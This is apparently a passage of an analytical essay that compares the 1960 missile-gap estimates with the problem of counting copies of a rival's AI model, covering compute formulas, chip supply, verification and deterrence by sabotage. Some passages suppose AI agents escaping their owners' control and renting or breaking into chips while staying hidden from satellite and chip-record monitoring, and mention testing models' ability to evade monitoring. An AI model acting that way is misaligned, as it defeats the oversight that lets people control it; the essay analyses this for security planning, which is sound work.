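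He found that in the late 1980s both sides had enough weapons that would survive an attack, even when not on heightened alert, that neither would gain much by striking first. He also found that putting forces on alert early in a crisis improves stability, since bombers ready to take off and submarines at sea are harder to destroy. Many people believe that alerts reduce stability, and the index leaves out one reason they might. An alert also looks like preparation for an attack, and on Schelling's account it can make the other side's warning system more likely to produce a fatal false alarm. Paul Davis, also of RAND, raised a more basic difficulty in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989). He considered leaders who might attack out of desperation and fatalism, without making the kind of calculation the index assumes.

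Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* that arms reductions alone could make the balance less stable, because the type of weapon and the way it is based matter more than the total. Schelling had earlier made a similar argument about a country that needs ten of its missiles to survive an attack. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground, and a treaty allows both sides 20 missiles, an attack with all 20 would leave about ten, which is barely enough. If the treaty allows 100, an attack with all 100 would leave about 50.

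Missile defences can also reduce stability. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so it would help the side that struck first. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences would generally reduce stability, although a small defence against accidental launches or attacks by third countries might not.

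### Hiding weapons, and hiding that there are none

These models take the counts as given, but governments influence what their enemies believe. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* observes that two states would almost always do better to settle than to fight. They may fail to settle partly because each has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Khrushchev had a reason to make his claim that missiles were in mass production whether he had four or 400, so a careful listener should have learned very little from it.

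Secrecy can deter an attack even where boasting does not. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have developed weapons of mass destruction. The small power decides whether to invest in weapons and can refuse inspections, and the big power must decide whether to attack without knowing if the weapons exist. In the model, ambiguity reduces the spread of arms because a country that can keep its enemy guessing has less reason to build weapons. But ambiguity also leads to harmful mistakes by hiding information, and it does not always protect the small power from attack.

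The first half of this describes Khrushchev well. The Soviet Union rejected Open Skies, built a handful of SS-6s and got some of the benefit of a large force while it waited for better missiles. In the earlier example, the American belief that the Soviet Union had 200 missiles, when it had four, gave it useful protection by raising the threshold for an American first strike from 0.10 to 0.48.

The second half fits less well. The costly mistake was an American build-up rather than an American attack, and the model does not account for an enemy that responds by buying a thousand missiles of its own. It also assumes that the small power can decide whether anyone inspects it. Khrushchev lost that choice when the first satellite film came back in 1960. His bluff depended on secrecy, and he does not seem to have had a good plan for what to do once the secrecy ended.

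Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, asked where states' uncertainty about each other's strength comes from. In their models, two states begin with no secrets, invest in arms and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight a war whose result depends on the arms they bought. Across a large class of such models, states want to keep their rivals uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If a rival were certain that a state had bought 100 missiles, the state could secretly buy 50, save the money and expect the same settlement. The rival can work this out, so it cannot remain certain.

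This is close to what happened on the Soviet side, where Khrushchev bargained over Berlin as though he had a large force and saved the cost of building one. The model fits the American side poorly. It gives both sides reason to hide their forces, but the United States published so much about its own that the CIA expected Soviet planners to predict them from open sources. This openness may have come from pressure by Congress and the press, which the model does not cover, rather than from strategy.

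Secret arming can provoke an attack as well as spoil a bargain. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) showed that if everyone can see a state arming, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the state from building up rapidly. If nobody can see it, the state may try to complete its arsenal before anyone finds out, and its enemies, knowing this, may attack without firm evidence. They are more likely to attack the more effective a preventive war would be.

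American officials in 1959 were in nearly this position. They expected the Soviet Union to have a force that could threaten SAC within two years, but they could not find it. The United States nevertheless did not attack. The model can account for this, since Soviet bombers would have made a preventive war very damaging to the United States, but so can many other explanations, including an American reluctance to start a war at all. The case is therefore consistent with the model but supports it only weakly.

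Khrushchev had reason to fear looking either weak or strong. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, describes this dilemma for a country with two enemies, one inclined to attack it if it is weak and the other to pre-empt it if it is becoming strong. Ambiguity can be the best policy, depending on how aggressive the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is. The Soviet Union had only one main enemy, but officials there disagreed about the size of Soviet forces. General Power and Kaysen both considered a first strike in September 1961, from opposite beliefs about the Soviet count, so no single number would have reassured them both.

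Brendan Green and Austin Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* examines long peacetime competitions in which a secret capability loses some of its value once the enemy can prepare for it, but impresses nobody while it stays secret. Green and Long dispute a common view that states have little reason to reveal secret weapons. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability if the capability can potentially be duplicated and if the enemy's ability to counter it is in doubt. A reply by Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, addresses the danger that secret technology spreads.

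Green and Long's argument explains American actions better than Soviet ones. In October 1961 the United States revealed what its intelligence had found but said little about how. It could replace any satellite it lost, and the Soviet Union had no quick way to stop them all from taking pictures. The Soviet Union could build more missiles or protect them better, but this would take years. The United States gained politically at once, in talks with allies and over Berlin. Advisers in Washington had worried that disclosure would prompt a Soviet build-up. The theory only partly covers this risk, because it is mainly about losing the use of a capability by revealing it.

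Khrushchev had almost no operational ICBMs to reveal, and he could not prove that he had any without helping the United States find them. An unprotected missile is close to useless for retaliation once the enemy knows where it is, so even an honest account of his force would have weakened it. By contrast, a country with submarines can show them publicly and then hide them again at sea.

### Why the estimators believed it

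In models like these, a government draws sensible conclusions from what it sees. If a real government doesn't, a bluff may succeed mainly because its audience misreads the evidence. In a 2009 article, *Assessing Capabilities in International Politics*, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon gave a psychological account of the missile gap, treating it as a case of "biased overestimation". On this view, thin evidence alone does not explain the errors.

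Even Army and Navy intelligence, which had nothing to gain from a large Soviet missile force, expected far too many missiles. People also kept finding new reasons to expect a large force. When the predicted bombers did not appear, they took this as evidence that the Soviet Union was concentrating on missiles, and they took a pause in missile tests as evidence that it was ready to deploy them.

But a long run of errors in one direction is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The agencies shared most of their information and one important assumption, that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces. If that assumption was wrong, every estimate that used it would be wrong in the same direction, even if each analyst reasoned well. A general tendency to exaggerate threats also does not easily explain the underestimates of the 1960s.

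Scholars disagree about how officials handle uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, describes the main positions. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, typically expect officials to judge uncertainty rationally. Political psychologists often expect them to be overconfident. Overconfidence explains well why the 1960 estimate's range of 140 to 200 missiles was too narrow to include the actual number, four, but not why the range was too high rather than too low.

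Another explanation is mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an enemy thinks like oneself. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), estimators projected American preferences and industrial abilities onto the Soviet Union. They assumed that it would build a large fleet of intercontinental bombers, as the United States had, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. Mirror-imaging explains the bomber gap well but the missile gap badly, because the United States was itself limiting its clumsy first missiles while it waited for Minuteman. An analyst who assumed that Soviet planners thought like American ones would have predicted a small SS-6 force and been about right.

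Some writers put more weight on the psychology and politics surrounding the estimates. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) treats the missile gap as a mistaken "sprint" for a new military technology, driven by cognitive and cultural biases that make people see threats where there are none. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* emphasises election politics and credits Eisenhower and his last two defence secretaries with understanding the nuclear balance better than their critics did. Politics helps explain why the gap became so famous and why Kennedy found it hard to drop, but it cannot explain the secret projection of 500 missiles in December 1957, nearly three years before the election.

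The way the error ended helps somewhat in choosing between these accounts. Between June and September 1961, the agreed estimate fell from 50–100 launchers to 10–25. The agencies had the same budgets to defend and mostly the same analysts, but much better photographs. Bias and self-interest had influenced the estimates mainly where evidence was missing. The Air Force continued to dissent about future Soviet missiles, which no satellite could photograph.

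## Counting the copies of an AI opponent, 2025–2026

Some recent writers on AI and international security expect governments to face a harder version of the counting problem of 1960. The opponent might be a state that uses AI, or a group of AI agents acting on its own. Either would work through copies, which are running instances of an AI model. Anyone with a stored model can run many copies at once, limited by compute, the processing capacity of the available AI chips.

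### Why the number matters

Copies of an AI can write software, search for security flaws and do research, so their number is a rough measure of the workforce an opponent could assign to a cyberattack or a new weapon. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AIs able to copy themselves could far outnumber people. They write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments could disagree about which of them is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win.

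Rendall and colleagues also fear that a government might attack early in a crisis if it believed a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missiles. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could stop even a superhuman AI from finding them. They answer that the government's fear could be dangerous even if it were unjustified.

Other writers expect attacks on the AI projects themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that governments have an incentive to go to war to keep an adversary from getting artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they believe it would let its owner dominate everyone else. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such an attack would have to come before the AI was finished. The targets would be data centres and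 chip factories. An attacker could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and might hope to keep the war limited.

A government considering this would need to know how many copies the rival runs, and how many it could still run on its surviving chips. People would likewise want to know the size of a group of AI agents before trying to shut it down, and the agents might want to know how many copies people could use against them.

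*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise about an AI race between the United States and China. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. The findings come from three facilitators' recollections of a game designed around a race. They suggest that a preventive attack readily occurs to people who are losing such a race, but they can't show how likely a real attack is.

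### An estimate from chips

An analyst can estimate the number of copies by dividing the total work that an opponent's chips can do by the work that one copy needs. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for every active parameter. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. This gives

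copies = (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any particular opponent.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 |
| Operations per second per chip | 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 0.3 |
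| Active parameters | 10^11 (100 billion) |
| Tokens per second per copy | 50 |

The chips together perform 3 × 10^19 useful operations per second, and each copy needs 10^13, so the opponent can run 3 million copies, or 30 per chip. The chip speed of 10^15 operations per second is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

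An outsider's highest plausible estimate of the number of chips might be four times the lowest, and the same might be true of utilisation. Estimates of a secret model's size could span a factor of ten. Multiplying these gives a 160-fold range. If 3 million copies is the geometric midpoint, the range runs from about 240,000 to 38 million.

The extremes occur only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a ratio scale, and each range is 90 percent likely to contain the true value, the combined 90 percent range runs from 660,000 copies to 14 million, a factor of about 21. The American agencies' 1960 range of 140 to 200 missiles spanned a factor of only 1.4.

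Published estimates are no more precise. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, started from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025. It combined a calculation based on those chips with usage statistics to estimate 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. On software tasks, however, the model needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the chips' speed by a guess at the brain's speed,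 gives only about 100,000.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) put the number of "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026 at 6.8 million, slightly below what Epoch AI had estimated for one company months earlier. It based one of its estimates on AI companies' revenue, which measures what customers pay for, but an opponent preparing an attack would not be limited by what it could sell. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of earlier forecasts, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as saying there could be 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

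### Reading, memory and speed

The formula overestimates the number of copies because it leaves out memory and counts every token the chips process as one that a copy writes. Copies usually read much more than they write.

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of everything that copy of the model has read and written so far. Running copies in large groups is efficient because many can share one fetch of the parameters, but each copy has its own record, which grows with the text. When copies work on long documents or large programs, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

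Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how this would affect the real output of about 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, roughly 40 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, if they all ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. The table compares its results with those from the formula, assuming the same 30 percent utilisation and 32 billion active parameters, the number in earlier versions of the model.

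| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Formula, ignoring reading | Formula, including reading | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 195 billion written per second | 22 billion | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 195 billion | 7.5 billion | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 195 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion |

Once the formula includes reading, it works well for short texts. For the longest texts, its estimate is still three times too high, because memory becomes the bottleneck and each new token takes more computation. If each copy writes 50 tokens per second, the same chips could support 400 million copies with short texts or 10 million with long ones. An observer who knew the exact number of chips and the model, but not what the copies were doing, could therefore be wrong by a factor of 40.

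The owner can also choose between more copies and faster ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, calculates this trade-off for a very large future model running on 1,000 specialised chips, which together equal 100,000 H100s in computing power. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each of the faster copies would work 30 times as quickly, but their combined output would be only about a fifteenth as large.

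The higher figure looks optimistic. It needs about 4 × 10^20 operations per second by the formula, four times the chips' maximum at ordinary precision. The owner could get close only by using much lower-precision arithmetic at almost perfect efficiency.

Changes in chips and software also make old counts unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who tracked only computing capacity would have missed more than half of the increase in agent capacity.

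### Disputes over the inputs

China's chip supply is the most disputed of the hardware numbers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 and a seventh as fast as its B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is about 1/25 of Nvidia's.

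Sales figures for China conflict. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of data from the market researcher IDC, puts shipments there in the first half of 2026 at 678,000 chips for Nvidia and 572,000 for Huawei. But Huawei's chairman Eric Xu says his company's chips have overtaken Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although Huawei concedes Nvidia's share is hard to measure. The two claims may cover different periods or measure sales differently. Xu also has a commercial reason to claim the lead, much as Khrushchev had a political reason to do so.

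Which company is ahead makes little difference to an estimate of copies. If every chip Huawei makes in 2026 matched its best one, the year's production would equal 750,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025 was more than twice that.

Smuggled chips are a larger problem because official sales figures and the IDC shipment data leave them out. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. With the illustrative values, 10,000 chips could run 300,000 copies and 140,000 could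 run about 4 million.

Model size is uncertain even when the developer is American. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the leading AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 40,000 H100s running at 30 percent utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in three months.

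Outsiders may have underestimated how many copies of its model Anthropic could run, even if they overestimated the company as American analysts had overestimated the Soviet Union. The compute needed for training grows with the number of active parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Suppose an analyst's estimate of training compute is four times too high, and the model and its training text are both smaller than the analyst thinks by the same proportion. The model then has half as many active parameters as the analyst thinks, so twice as many copies would fit on the same chips. Each copy would still be as capable as the analyst believed, because the analyst could already test the released model.

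### What an observer can see

Large data centres are much easier to find than Soviet missiles were. They take years to build, cover large sites and need their own power lines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a project that uses satellite images and building permits to track data centres' computing power, electricity use and construction. The largest data centre Epoch AI lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

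Power limits how many chips a site can run, but analysts need to know which chips the site uses to convert power into compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) made this conversion for OpenAI, which has disclosed its total power capacity.

| End of year | OpenAI's power | Estimated H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 1,900 |
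| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 1,100 |

Newer chips do more computation per watt, so an analyst who saw the 1.9 gigawatts but assumed 2023 chips would have estimated 980,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half of Epoch AI's figure.

Chip sales fill in some of what the pictures leave out, but Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives those as ranges too. Records of who bought a chip don't show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, while Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ran from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. These companies publish accounts and work in open societies, so a fourfold uncertainty about a secretive government seems reasonable, perhaps even low.

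The Corona satellite programme could settle the missile count because a missile of that period needed a launch site that was recognisable in satellite photographs. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or running a million copies that search for security flaws. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. *AI 2027* forecast that a leading company would use only 6 percent of its compute for copies that do AI research, but an owner could move most of the rest to a single purpose without any visible construction.

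AI agents that had escaped their owners' control would be much harder to find this way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers use less than half of the world's total, which was about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. If agents rented or broke into one in ten thousand of the other chips, they would have at least 1,000, enough for 30,000 copies by the formula. Satellite images would show no difference, and the chip records would list someone else as the user. The best evidence would come from cloud companies' billing and security records.

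Even close inspection may not reveal how well the software works. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusually deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to combine it. An intelligence agency working from photographs and electricity bills would know far less.

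Training records can also mislead. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and gets a score called loss. A lower loss generally means a better model. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points below it.

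Total training compute has a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that one of OpenAI's early reasoning models improved a great deal from extra training that used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), its rivals would disable the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on the model's training and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres.

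The threat works only if rivals can tell when to carry it out, and Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that they often could not. A state might miss a real project because it was spread across many sites or needed fewer chips than expected. It might also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance and attack.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think a project to build superintelligence would be too large to hide, and that outsiders could easily distinguish it from civilian AI. The first claim is plausible as long as such a project needs enormous data centres, although Kaplan's figures make that less certain. The second looks weak, because the companies closest to building such systems also serve around a billion users and can use the same chips for both.

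The difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress is a serious objection to *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it does not defeat every form of the proposal. Hardware is visible, so a state can see that a rival is building ten new data centres and threaten to attack them if construction continues. Such a threat would be less useful against a sudden improvement in software, and it would invite attacks on a great deal of ordinary commercial activity.

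The threat of sabotage also depends on knowing what would survive. Suppose a rival has 100,000 chips and an attacker destroys 80 percent of them. By the formula, the remaining 20,000 can still run 600,000 copies. The model itself is harder to destroy than a missile because the rival could keep dozens of spares. Kimi K2.6, for example, takes up about 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI, and fits on a portable drive. An attack on data centres would reduce the number of running copies for a time, perhaps for years if chips were scarce, but could not reliably eliminate the opponent.

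### When knowing more is dangerous

Information about a rival is useful only if it can change what a state does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, though they reject it, partly because the race itself could destroy the winner. In the dilemma, each side gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone, and 0 if only the other side races. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, so neither side has any use for information about the other's plans.

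Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also shows it. For example, suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, racing alone 2, a race between both 1 and holding back alone 0. The state should then race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be racing. A false estimate of the rival's programme can therefore start a race that a reliable inspection could have prevented.

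Information about capabilities, as distinct from intentions, can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how cautious to be. Caution slows a team down, but the winner's caution determines whether its AI is safe. In the model, the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities and their own.

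A simple case with two teams shows why. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the team whose capability minus caution is higher wins. The winner's caution, also from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI is safe. Each team values only its own safe victory. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each does best with a caution of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker will give up all its caution to win, so the most caution the stronger can keep and still win equals its lead in capability. That lead averages one third, which raises the average risk to 67 percent.

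*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows two opposing effects in a more general model. Rivals who learn they are close compete harder and take more risks, while those who learn the gap is large can relax. In the two-team example, a quarter of the possible pairs have a lead above 0.5, and for those pairs knowing the gap makes disaster less likely. In the general model, knowing the gap raises the overall risk only when a small lead is decisive enough.

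These models are about accidents in a race, and in neither can one team attack the other. This matters for the second effect, because a state that learns it is hopelessly behind might relax, as in the model, or might bomb the leader's data centres while it still can, as the losing blocs did in the simulation games. Revealing a large lead is therefore safer if the state that is behind cannot stop the leader, or trusts the leader not to use the advantage against it.

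### Checking without giving secrets away

Many proposals for agreements on AI would monitor training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that compute is useful to monitor because developers can estimate it before they train a model, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much the developers used without learning how the model works. The paper also acknowledges that compute is only a rough guide to risk.

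Kaplan's figures added to that concern. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called them "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. If frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, unmonitored chips may be enough to build dangerous ones. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's models, not all, and that the strongest might have used more. His reply narrows the claim but doesn't refute it, because developers will probably need less compute to reach the same capability later.

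One response is to monitor smaller projects. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the earlier threshold. About 4,000 H100s could perform that many operations in three months, so inspectors would have many more sites to watch. A rule about training also misses stolen copies of a model, because a thief needs only enough chips to run it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that theft of models or technical secrets was among the most common events in their games.

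*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check what chips are doing. One uses security features built into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each approach had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and all six were fully independent, a cheat would escape them all less than 2 percent of the time. Much of the hardware still needs research, and a state that controls the building where it is installed has many chances to tamper with it.

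In September 2026 Anthropic offered in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It also planned to admit outside evaluators. Satellites cannot show how a company divides its compute, and knowing this would considerably narrow an estimate of the number of copies.

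In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. A laboratory would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic preferred to combine tests of finished models, including their ability to evade monitoring, with measures of how much AI contributes to AI development.

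All of this depends on developers or governments giving outsiders access, which they have reasons to resist. Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. Readers then had to trust METR, which is probably acceptable between companies in one country but much harder between the United States and China.

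DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied a way around this problem. Their players are computer agents that can read one another's commitments. An agent can promise to reveal a secret only to a counterpart that has bound itself to respond in an acceptable way, which Khrushchev had no means of doing when he bargained over Berlin. They proved that, under certain conditions, agents with private information can reach an efficient agreement this way without a mediator.

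The result depends on commitments that the other side can read and that nobody can break. AI agents might be able to make such commitments by showing each other their programs, although each agent would still have to prove that it was running the program it showed. Governments cannot bind themselves this way. The closest they can come is to release information in stages, with each side's next disclosure depending on the other's last.

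### Where the missile comparison fails

In 1961 the Soviet Union had a definite number of missiles, and an estimate confirmed by photographs could have stayed accurate for months. An AI opponent has a definite number of chips, but the number of copies they run depends on the model, the length of the texts and the speed the owner chooses. Because all three can change within hours, even a perfect count of copies could be out of date the same day.

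The assurance formula also assumes that each missile succeeds or fails independently, but copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way into a protected network. If the copies were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 21 percent for 240,000 copies and 95 percent for 3 million. If every hundred copies are worth only one independent attempt, the chance for 3 million falls to 3 percent. An analyst who doesn't know how alike the attempts are can therefore make a far larger error than a miscount of the copies would cause.

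Capability makes the comparison harder still. Each additional missile of the same type does about as much damage as the first, so the threat grows predictably with the count. A million copies of a model that cannot do a task may accomplish nothing, while ten copies of a slightly better model might be enough. American analysts in 1960 could observe Soviet test flights and estimate how accurate each missile was, but a developer can test its AI in private, and those tests may not show what the AI could do in a war.

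Wohlstetter warned that a Soviet planner would not share American doubts about Soviet missiles. The owner of an AI system, by contrast, may share many of its rival's doubts about the system. The owner knows how many chips it has and which model they run, but may not know how the copies would perform in a real attack or whether they would follow orders.
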